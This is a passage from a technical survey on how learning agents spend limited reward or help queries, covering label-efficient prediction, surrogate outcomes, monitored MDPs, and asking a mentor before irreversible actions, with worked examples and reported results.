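Once the queries are gone, the agent follows the third column. It explores where it can recover and hedges where it can't, as long as the probability of the good case is below 1/2. An agent without a trustworthy prior can't check that condition. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies such an agent with no mentor to ask. The agent can follow a given policy or do nothing, and it only learns by acting when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic.

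If the expert is right only 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, answers about the reversible cases are worth nothing, so there is even less reason to ask about them.

### When decisions arrive one at a time

Usually the agent can't see the whole list in advance, so it has to compare the gain from asking now with what the query might gain later. Suppose it has one query left, only traps lie ahead, and the gain from asking about each one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. At the last decision, any gain justifies using the query. One decision earlier, saving the query is worth 2 on average, so the agent should ask only for a gain above 2. In general, if the cutoff at one decision is V, the cutoff at the decision before it is 2 + V²/8.

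| Decisions still to come | Ask if the gain is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 |

Over eleven decisions, an agent that follows these cutoffs gains about 3.5. An agent that uses its query on the first decision gains 2 on average, as does one that saves it for the last. Saving it is worse in practice because a task may end before the query is used.

*Learning to Trust* (2025) builds this reasoning into the agent's model of its task. The agent can request suggestions from people, but only a limited number of times, because people would tire of constant requests. The state includes the number of requests left, and at zero the agent can no longer ask. A planner that maximizes reward over these states then finds the cutoffs automatically. Each request can also reduce the agent's reward, in which case the gain from asking has to exceed that reduction plus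 the shadow price.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a simpler rule, in which a robot asks a person when its learning stalls. This saves queries while the robot is doing well on its own. But a stall shows only that the robot has a problem, and the person's answer may still not change what the robot does.

In a bandit, the agent has a reason to query early, because an answer improves every later round. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, prove that if all rounds are alike, the agent can spend its whole budget at the start without loss, just as it can when queries have a price. Under their analysis, the regret bound doubles if the agent gets its 100 queries at a steady rate over the 10,000 rounds instead of all at the start. If it gets them all in the last 100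 rounds, its regret grows in proportion to T.

Spending each query as soon as it arrives fails badly when rounds differ. In an example from Efroni and colleagues, there are two kinds of users, and the agent has a 50% chance of receiving a new query in each round. An adversary sends a user of the first kind whenever a query arrives and one of the second kind otherwise. An agent that spends every query immediately never learns anything about the second kind. Over 10,000 rounds it makes about 5,000 queries and still has an expected regret of at least 2,500.

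Their remedy is to query an action's reward only while the range of plausible averages for that action is wider than about 1/√B, where B is the budget received so far. With 100 queries the cutoff is 0.1, and with 400 it is 0.05. The agent therefore stops asking about familiar users and saves its queries for unfamiliar ones. This rule protects against such a malicious sequence, which a real service is unlikely to meet, and against new kinds of users arriving late, which does happen.

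### Label-efficient prediction

The oldest theory of query budgets makes no assumption about how outcomes arise. In label-efficient prediction, which Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997, the agent picks one of K actions in each of T rounds and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. It doesn't see the outcome unless it asks, and it can ask at most B times. Each answer reveals the loss that every action would have incurred in that round. The spam filter is an example if it has a fixed number of questions instead of a penalty for each one.

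Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, established matching upper and lower bounds for this problem. The textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives the rule in a simple form:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Ask for the outcome with probability B/T.
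4. After an answer, multiply each action's weight by e^(−η × loss × T/B), where η sets the speed of learning.

With 400 queries for 10,000 rounds, the agent asks about once in 25 rounds and counts each observed loss 25 times, which makes its estimate of the total loss correct on average. The timing has to be random because an adversary that knew which rounds the agent would check could make a bad action look good in those rounds.

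The expected regret of this rule is at most

T × √(2 ln K / B).

With two actions, no algorithm can guarantee less than 0.14 × T/√B. For 10,000 rounds:

| Budget | The rule's regret is at most | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,177 | 140 |
| 400 | 589 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 118 | 14 |

The proof of the lower bound, like the one for paid observations, uses a slightly biased coin. The agent has to guess each toss. For a budget of 100 queries, the coin lands heads either 52.5% or 47.5% of the time. After observing 100 tosses, the agent still has at least a 28% chance of being wrong about which side is favored. Guessing the less likely side loses 0.05 per round on average, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.28 = 140.

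So the average regret per round depends on the number of queries and hardly at all on the number of rounds, T. It approaches zero even if the number of queries grows only slightly faster than log T.

A rule that asks at random can exceed its query budget. To keep this risk below about 1%, an agent with 400 queries should set its probability of asking as if it had only about 341. That leaves around 15% of the budget unused on average. A practical system could count its remaining queries and use the surplus near the end.

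The bound also depends on what each query reveals. If a query reveals only the loss of the action the agent took, the best possible rate is T√(K/B), as Audibert and Bubeck (2010) show in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*. Increasing the number of actions from 2 to 50 then multiplies the regret by 5, compared with 2.4 when a query reveals the loss of every action.

These are worst cases, and an agent often needs far fewer queries. When one action never makes a mistake, regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/B instead of 1/√B. Castro, Hellström and van Erven, in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, give a rule that adapts the number of queries to the problem's difficulty. In easy cases it needs about √T queries over T rounds, or 100 over 10,000 rounds, and in hard cases it queries often enough to keep the best possible regret.

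### What the budget buys

An answer can also arrive before the agent acts. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, consider a platform that can send a limited number of posts to human reviewers. A reviewer names the best action for that post, and the platform takes it. If the platform learns nothing about the posts it doesn't send, its regret is of the order of

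min(T/√B, T²/B²).

For 10,000 posts, the two terms are equal at about 464 reviews. With fewer reviews, reviewing a post before acting is no better than getting its label afterwards, apart from constant factors. With 1,000 reviews, regret falls to about 100, compared with 316 when the labels arrive afterwards.

If the platform also sees afterwards how every action would have done on every post, 1,000 reviews lower its regret from about 100 to about 10. This is because regret compares the platform with the best single action for all posts. When the right action varies a lot from post to post, the platform does better than that single action on the reviewed posts, which makes up for its mistakes elsewhere. The platform learns quickly without reviews when the right action varies little.

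Extra answers can also be worth almost nothing at first. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, add a loss of 1 each time the agent changes its action, as when a company has to reconfigure a system. The agent sees the loss of its own action in every round for free and can make a limited number of extra observations of other actions. Up to logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is

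K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

until the number of extra observations reaches about the same figure. After that it is T√(K/B), where B counts only the extra observations. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, regret stays near 585 for the first 585 extra observations or so. Quadrupling them to 2,340 then halves it.

In the hardest problems of this kind, the agent learns from its own losses only when it switches, and it can switch at most about 585 times without excessive loss. It therefore already has about 585 useful observations, and a few more make little difference. A small budget of extra observations would be more useful on another task.

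If the budget instead covers all observations, including those of the agent's own action, regret is about T√(K/B) at every budget, the same as without switching costs. To achieve this, Cheng and colleagues divide the rounds into batches, keep one action throughout each batch, and observe all actions in one randomly chosen round. With two actions and 400 observations, there are 200 batches of 50 rounds. Observing only the chosen action works equally well for small budgets, but in this example more of these observations stop reducing regret beyond about 585, so further queries should go to actions the agent isn't taking.

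### Looking at a cheap signal first

Sometimes the agent gets a hint about whether a query will be useful. A health app that sends exercise prompts can automatically record the user's activity over the next hour, but finding out whether the user's health improved is expensive. The activity is a surrogate outcome, an early and cheap stand-in for the result that matters. In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026), the agent acts, sees the surrogate without using up a measurement, and then decides whether to use one of its B measurements of the true outcome.

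The Audited Surrogate Bandit sets the probability of measuring the true outcome by multiplying two quantities and scaling the product to fit the budget. The first is how much the policies still under consideration disagree about the action, since an outcome can't separate policies that would all have done the same thing. The second is how uncertain the true outcome remains after the agent sees the surrogate.

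Measuring some outcomes more often than others would normally bias what the agent learns. The rule corrects for this by recording

prediction + (outcome − prediction) / (probability of measuring)

when it measures, and the prediction alone when it doesn't. Suppose it predicts 0.6, the truth is 0.9 and the probability of measuring is 0.25. It records 1.8 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.9. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are poor.

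For N candidate policies, regret is at most about

√(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

and no algorithm can avoid the factor √(T/B) in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. The surrogate can't remove the effect of a small budget in general, but in some problems it makes an enormous difference. Lee and Kosorok construct one with two actions in which the true outcome is usually 1/2 whatever the agent does, and only occasionally shows which action is better. The surrogate reveals when such an occasion has come, without revealing the better action. An agent that waits for the signal needs one measurement and has an expected regret of at most 1/2. If the agent has to decide before seeing the surrogate, its worst-case regret is at least T/(8B), which is 12.5 for 10,000 rounds and 100 measurements.

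In simulations with 100,000 rounds, 8 actions, 256 policies and 3,000 measurements, the rule had substantially lower regret than versions that used only one of the two quantities. It also did much better than measuring at random or measuring the first 3,000 outcomes. Measuring the first outcomes failed here because the policies disagreed only in some situations, so many early measurements gave the agent no useful information.

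Lee and Kosorok also ran a more realistic test on KuaiRec, a set of records from a video app. In each of 22,417 rounds, the agent chose one of five videos. The surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the true outcome was the fraction of the video watched. They compared the full rule with a version that ignored the surrogate when deciding what to measure, at budgets from 2% to 24% of rounds. The full rule's advantage was clearest at 4–8%, or roughly 900 to 1,800 measurements. At 2%, the initial measurements used most of the budget, leaving few for the agent to allocate, and at 24% both versions had plenty of measurements. At some budgets the two versions ended with nearly equally good policies, so the surrogate mainly helped the agent lose less while learning.

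### Choosing which rewards to label

A budget can also apply to data that already exists. A company may have millions of recorded steps from a robot without rewards, and only enough people to label a few thousand. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) train a reward model on the labeled steps, use it to fill in the other rewards, and learn a policy from the completed records. The agent takes no actions while it gathers labels, so it can't explore, and the only decision is which steps to label.

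They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms. One depends on the recorded steps, and no label can reduce it. The other grows with the reward model's uncertainty in the situations that the best policy would visit. Labels should therefore go to those situations, but the agent doesn't yet know the best policy. Their method, SURE, uses its current policy as a guide and scores each unlabeled step by

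reachability × σ²/(1 + σ²),

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about the step. Reachability is high if the step tends to lead to situations that currently look valuable. (The method also mixes in how common such steps are in the records, in case the current estimates are wrong.) It labels the step with the highest score, retrains and scores the rest again.

In a small simulated task with 48 states and 4,096 recorded steps, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return that an agent gets with every step labeled. Random labeling needed 132. The larger tests included a maze and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The table shows the share of distinct states that each method had to label to reach the same 95%:

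| Method | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty alone | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Reachability alone | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random | 2.88% | 7.06% |

In the maze, asking wherever the model was most uncertain was hardly better than asking at random, because many uncertain places were nowhere near a good route.

SURE's advantage over random labeling depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of states and random labeling needed 0.36%. Since SURE retrains its policy after every label, random labeling may be the better choice at that level if computing is expensive and labels are fairly cheap. The retraining is much easier to justify for the last few percentage points of return, where random labeling needs about ten times as many labels.

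## Choosing which rewards to query in tasks with many steps

In the maze test, Zhang and colleagues' method needed fewer labels because it ignored places that no good route passes through. An agent that acts in an MDP and pays c for each reward it sees can save queries in the same way, and can also skip places that every route passes through.

### Which rewards can change the decision

Suppose the running example now has two steps, which the agent repeats for ten episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). In each episode, the agent first walks through a hall, where the reward is some fixed number between 0 and 100, and then chooses between the old action and the new one. The agent is far more uncertain about the hall's reward than about any other, but every policy collects that reward once per episode, so knowing it can't change the choice and querying it is worth 0. Querying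 the new action's reward is still worth up to 1.7, as in the bandit where the agent pays to see the reward of an action it takes.

Krueger and colleagues call states like the hall unavoidable. Their example is the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game.

The same reasoning works for states that only some policies visit. Let f₁(s) and f₂(s) be the average number of visits that two policies make to state s, and r(s) the reward there. The difference between the policies' total rewards is

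Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s)) × r(s),

where the sum runs over all states. A reward matters only as far as the policies that might be best differ in how often they collect it. In an example from Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, a robot gathers food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only four moves, which leaves two routes that could be best. Both routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. That takes two queries instead of four.

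Which rewards are worth querying depends on where in the task the agent has a choice. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compare two small tasks. In Late Fork, the agent follows a single path and has a choice only at the end, so only the rewards at the fork are worth querying. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and leads to separate paths, so every reward along them helps the agent decide which path to take.

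If the agent can query only the state it is in, it must reach a state before it can query the reward there. Suppose one attempt in 20 reaches a certain state, and on each attempt the agent gives up 0.5 of reward that it could have earned elsewhere. It then gives up 10 of reward on average for each observation in that state, in addition to the query cost c.

On the other hand, the agent sees where its actions lead whether or not it queries their rewards. In a bandit, trying an action that looks worse is pointless unless the agent queries the reward. In an MDP, the agent can explore first to learn where actions lead and query rewards later. If it finds that four of five doors open into the same room, it has two rooms to query instead of five. This exploration requires no queries, but the agent still gives up whatever reward it could have earned in the meantime.

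### Early methods

Krueger and colleagues built their methods for MDPs on posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws one MDP from its posterior each episode and follows the best policy for it. The simplest way to add queries is to query the reward the first N times the agent takes each action in each state.

They proposed choosing N with simulated query rollouts. The agent draws a possible environment from its posterior, simulates all its episodes there with a given N, and records the reward minus the query costs. It repeats this for a few values of N and uses the best one. A faster version assumes that the agent learns the rewards it queries without visiting the states where they occur. The agent can rerun this version before every episode and so adjust N to the time remaining.

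A single N still pays for unavoidable states. Their other methods therefore estimate a separate value of information for each action a in each state s:

VOI = E[V(informed policy) − V(ignorant policy)],

where V is the expected reward per episode and the average runs over the environments the agent considers possible. The greedy version compares the agent as it is now with the same agent after it learns this one reward. The omniscient version compares an agent that knows every reward except this one with an agent that knows them all.

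The two versions can give different values when rewards matter only in combination. Suppose a familiar route earns 1.5, and a new route passes through two states that each give 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. If the agent learns that one of the new states is good, the new route still averages only 1.4, so the greedy value is 0. The omniscient value is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, because there is a 16% chance that both states are good and the new route earns 2. The greedy version has the same problem here as with the two 60% experts, and the omniscient version avoids it.

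The agent then pays for up to

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c

observations, where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how readily the agent queries. With a value of 0.08, 4,096 episodes and k = 1, that is about 328 observations at a query cost of 1 and 33 at a query cost of 10.

Krueger and colleagues tested these methods over 4,096 episodes at both query costs. One task, called long-Y, was a path of length 10 with a fork at the end, where only the last two states were worth querying. The value-based rules did better on this task because they didn't query the unavoidable states. Another task was a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end. There, the value-based rules found better policies than the simulated rollouts but did worse overall because of the cost of their many queries. Results on a four-by-four grid were similar to those on the chain. When c was 10, an agent that never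 queried did remarkably well on the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic.

The formula probably contributed to the excess queries, because it makes their number proportional to E, whereas the best number in a bandit grows only as T^(2/3). Recalculating the value before each episode lowers the number as the agent learns, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might also help. The value-based rules also made too few of their queries early on. Each estimate came from a single simulated environment, and in many of those environments the reward being evaluated made no difference.

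Schulze and Evans tried to calculate the full value of a query by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state. A query is then an ordinary action that costs c and leads to a state with better beliefs, while acting without querying leaves the beliefs about rewards unchanged. The best plan over these enlarged states takes all later queries into account, so the agent doesn't stop querying too early. But there are far too many of these states to examine, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

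An existing algorithm of this kind, BAMCP, hardly ever queried. A query helps only if the agent later uses the answer, and BAMCP finished each simulation with a simple rule that didn't learn during the simulation. Even if one action had succeeded ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rule was just as likely to choose another. Queries therefore seemed only to reduce the agent's reward, and the rule could improve only through real queries, which the agent rarely made. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets the rule learn within each simulation and runs several simulations before it starts to neglect an option.

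The table shows the average total reward, at a query cost of 0.5, for BAMCP++ and two versions of a standard learner. The first version queries the reward on the first N visits to each action, and the second uses an adapted form of the mind-changing cost heuristic.

| Task | BAMCP++ | First N visits | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks with 5 states and 3 actions | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
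| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The fork tasks here are the larger versions, with five steps per episode. BAMCP++ did best on the random tasks and over 30 episodes, but over 50 episodes of Early Fork it fell well behind both alternatives. There it had to plan over 250 steps with the same 200,000 simulations per decision. Even in a bandit with 15 rounds, 100,000 simulations were too few for it to identify the first query as worthwhile. The simple rule had an advantage because Schulze and Evans had tuned N on the random tasks and all the rewards were about equally noisy. A single N would work badly if some rewards were much noisier than others.

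Around the same time, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020) considered asking for advice instead of rewards. It gives the agent one extra action, which calls a teacher and is available in every state at a fixed cost. The agent uses the value of information to choose between this action and the ordinary ones, so a higher query cost makes it ask less. The algorithm, VOE/Q, builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action. It could therefore handle larger tasks than the methods above, including a maze and the Atari game Freeway. VOE/Q earned more with the teacher than standard reinforcement learning did alone, and it also did better than many other exploration methods when no teacher was available.

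### Asking what separates the best policies

The value-based rules of Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of each reward separately. Information-directed reward learning, the method of Lindner and colleagues, starts from the policies instead:

1. Draw several possible sets of rewards from the posterior and find the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is the most uncertain.
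3. Ask the question whose answer would tell the agent most about that difference.
4. Update the posterior and repeat.

A small calculation shows how this differs from asking wherever the agent is most uncertain. Suppose the agent's beliefs about different states are independent and each answer is exact. Learning r(s) then lowers the variance of the difference between two policies by

(f₁(s) − f₂(s))² × (variance of r(s)).

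An agent comparing two policies can score each state by multiplying the variance of its reward by the squared difference in how many times the policies are expected to visit it. A state with a variance of 4 that one policy visits 0.1 more times on average than the other scores 0.04. A state with a variance of 0.25 that one policy visits once and the other never visits scores 0.25. The agent should ask about the second state, although it is already much less uncertain about that state's reward.

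Lindner and colleagues measure information about the difference in reward between policies, rather than about which policy is best, because which one is best doesn't matter if several are almost equally good. Unlike information-directed sampling, their rule has no term for regret, because they assume that the expert's time is the only scarce resource. The agent can ask for the reward of any state, not just its current one, for a rating of a short clip of behavior, or for a comparison of two clips.

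They tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings of clips:

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clips chosen at random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Clips with the most uncertain rating | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| New candidate policies for every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

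Asking about the most uncertain clips was worse than asking at random. The uncertainty-based queries covered the whole corridor, while information-directed reward learning first asked about clips near the starting point and moved on as the robot's policy improved. It didn't always estimate the rewards more accurately overall, even though its policies were much better.

Saving queries took a lot of computing. A run with new candidates for every query took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. In a larger test on eight standard simulated tasks, with 1,400 comparisons of clips, the method did better on average than random questions, but it did worse in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah. It also took four times as long. The method seems worth using when each answer takes an expert's time, and hard to justify when answers come cheaply from a large pool of raters.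 All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true rewards, so they don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

Several recent methods use visits to judge how useful it is to learn a reward. Zhang and colleagues do this with recorded data. For a simplified version of their rule, they prove that the error due to missing labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, the same rate as the average regret per round of a bandit with B observations. *Ask to Learn* (2026) uses the difference in visits between two candidate policies to divide a fixed number of queries among actions and states. It adds a term for what a query reveals about where an action leads, which matters when the agent can't learn the layout without using queries.

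Lindner and colleagues point out that their method, because it focuses on the current decision, may learn too little about the rewards to choose well in another environment, where different policies might be best. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a method for learning the rewards themselves. The agent knows how the environment works, but not how good or bad it is to step in mud, water or lava. It chooses the starting point from which an expert's demonstration should reveal the most about those rewards, and repeats this until it has used up a fixed number of demonstrations.

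### When the reward may stay hidden

So far, the agent could see any reward by paying for it. But a supervisor may have gone home, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. Researchers introduced monitored Markov decision processes in 2024 to describe such cases. A monitored MDP adds a monitor to the environment, with its own states, actions and rewards. The agent maximizes the discounted sum

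E[Σ γᵗ (environment reward + monitor reward)],

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. (With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.) The monitor either shows the true environment reward or shows nothing, but the reward counts in both cases. Paying c for each observation is a special case, in which the monitor has a single state and the agent can always ask.

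The agent may need several steps before it can see a reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after it pushes a button to turn on a monitor, and it loses reward while the monitor is on. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and fetch the large coin, but the agent has to turn the monitor on at least once to learn this. An optimistic agent considers both coins equally valuable and takes the near one. Since it doesn't see the reward, its estimate never changes, so it keeps taking the small coin.

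Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with a simple rule. The agent finds the action it has tried least often, in any state. If it has neglected that action for too long, it goes to that state to try it. Otherwise it does what currently looks best. This works if the agent can eventually see every reward, but the agent spends much of its time visiting states that could never matter, and that share increases as the task grows.

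If some rewards are never visible, no amount of exploration can reveal the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a minimax-optimal policy as the target, meaning one that would be best if every reward that can never be seen had the lowest possible value. Suppose one path leads to gold, and another leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold. If the agent can see every reward at least sometimes, the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

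This is hedging, but only about what the agent can't find out. It also doesn't use a prior. If the new action's reward in the running example were permanently hidden and had a 0.6 chance of being good, taking that action would earn an average of 6 over ten rounds, but the minimax-optimal policy would still take the old action and earn 5.

### How Monitored MBIE-EB works

To reach this target, Kazemipour and colleagues extend model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), an optimistic algorithm. The agent keeps a model of the environment and the monitor. Each episode has one of two purposes.

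In an "optimize" episode, the agent plans as if each action earned

average environment reward + βₑ/√nₑ + average monitor reward + βₘ/√nₘ + β/√n.

Here nₑ is the number of times the agent has seen this environment reward, nₘ is the number of times it has taken the monitor action in that monitor state, and n is the number of times it has taken the combined action in the combined state. The three constants set the size of the bonuses, which shrink with experience as in UCB. If the agent has never seen the environment reward, it replaces the first two terms with the lowest possible reward. Without this change, the bonus for a hidden reward would never shrink and the agent would pursue it forever.

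Pessimism creates a problem of its own, because the agent would also avoid rewards that it merely hasn't seen yet. In an "observe" episode, the agent therefore ignores the task and tries to see new rewards. For each action whose reward it has never seen, it plans as if the action earned

1 − e^(−b/n),

plus a bonus for trying rare actions. This is the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible after n failed attempts. With b = 3, it is the highest chance that would still produce n failures in a row about 5% of the time. It falls from 0.95 after one failure to 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear.

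A schedule decides which kind of episode comes next. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total, so they become rarer over time. With a logarithm to base 2, there would be about 13 in the first 10,000 episodes. (Kazemipour and colleagues tuned the base by hand for each environment.)

They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy comes within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is at most proportional to

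S × A × H / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ),

where S and A are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing a reward. If the monitor shows rewards 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large, and Kazemipour and colleagues show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is too loose to predict how long learning will take. With γ = 0.99, the factor containing γ alone is ten billion.

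The experiments are more encouraging. In one task, Bottleneck, the agent gets a reward of 1 for treasure, 0.1 for gold and −10 for a snake. Several other cells also give −10, but the agent never sees their reward. It loses 0.2 per step while the monitor is on. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to turn the monitor off, avoid the cells with hidden rewards and fetch the treasure, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. It needed about 30% fewer steps when it had a full description of that unreliable monitor from the start. The method of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards, because it started with random guesses about those rewards and could never correct them. Pessimistic starting guesses would have fixed this, but even then the method learned more slowly than Monitored MBIE-EB when the monitor had many states.

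Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of their 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. None of these benchmarks has permanently hidden rewards, so the result shows that the algorithm explores more efficiently, while the only evidence that its pessimism helps comes from Bottleneck. The algorithm also has to count visits to every state, which limits it to small tasks.

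### Guessing the rewards nobody shows

An agent that treats every hidden reward as the worst possible one can be too cautious. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulate a robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10¹⁸ possible states. In one test, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the room. Under the minimax target, it shouldn't water anything on the right. The researchers instead train a neural network on the visible rewards and use its predictions wherever the reward is hidden. The robot then waters plants about equally well on both sides.

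The robot can also use the learned model to determine when it can stop asking to see rewards. In another test, each request to see a reward had a query cost of 0.2. With the model, the robot soon stopped asking. A version that treated unseen rewards as zero asked all the time, and one that learned only from visible rewards kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

Predictions can be wrong where nobody checks them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half of the room, with a penalty of 1 each time the robot watered one. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, because it had never seen a cactus in the left half and got no feedback in the right half that would reveal the mistake.

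They hedge according to how much the predictions disagree. They train 500 networks from different random starting points, repeatedly draw ten of them, and improve the policy against the one that predicts the least reward. In a further test, the robot could learn about both ordinary plants and cacti on the left, and encountered unfamiliar plants on the right. With a single network, it watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, as often as the ordinary plants nearby. With hedging, it watered that kind about a fifth as often and the ordinary plants about 16% more. The robot could not ask for rewards in this test, so it never learned whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

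## Asking before actions that cannot be undone

If the robot waters a cactus by mistake, it loses 1 point and can still do well with the next plant, but in the Heaven or Hell problem of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can't recover from its first mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, works through a nearly identical case. Two possible worlds differ only in which of two untried actions is safe. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other traps the agent at 0 forever. An agent that starts with the first action with probability p falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so over 10,000 steps the agent's expected regret is at least 5,000 in one of the worlds.

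Avoiding untried actions doesn't help either. Suppose the agent also has a familiar action that always gives a reward of 0.5. An agent that always takes it stays out of the trap, but gives up 5,000 in reward if one of the untried actions leads to Heaven.

### Why the usual guarantees assume recovery

Most regret guarantees don't cover problems where actions cannot be undone. Some authors assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Still others measure regret only on the states the agent reaches. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this last sense on a broad enough range of tasks eventually enter every trap they encounter.

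Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result. If an agent is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to reach its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent can make any number of mistakes, as long as it eventually acts as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. To guarantee this in every computable environment, it has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on a behavior after n attempts, it would fail in a computable environment that matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. Yet if each attempt has a 1% chance of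 destroying the agent, it has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

An agent with a prior can decide that another attempt isn't worth it. In one example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 afterwards, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second action will never give 1, so it sensibly stops trying it.

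An agent can also have low average regret and still be very likely to cause a catastrophe eventually. If it runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 0.005%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore requires that the agent's total chance of catastrophe, minus the mentor's, approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

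### Asking in unfamiliar states

In Plaut and colleagues' newer model, the mentor follows a fixed policy that doesn't have to be optimal. The agent can ask the mentor at any step before it acts, and it never sees a reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

One answer has to be useful in more than one state, because an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers and assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π the mentor's policy. Then, for some constant L,

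|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

If L = 1 and two states are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a 3 mm spot and the other a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the state description would have to place the two X-rays far apart.

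At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It gets a proposed action from a default learner, which would do well if no mistake were permanent.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it asked earlier and the mentor chose this same action, it finds the one nearest to the current state.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there isn't one, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
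4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent may therefore ask even when it has seen a very similar state, if the mentor took a different action there from the one the agent is considering. It also asks at randomly chosen steps, a fraction k/T of the total, to train the default learner, much as in label-efficient prediction.

### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues use three steps, which they call reductions, to extend their proof from ordinary prediction to permanent mistakes. Suppose T is 10,000, k is 1,000, L is 1, ε is 0.001, and each state is described by one number between 0 and 1.

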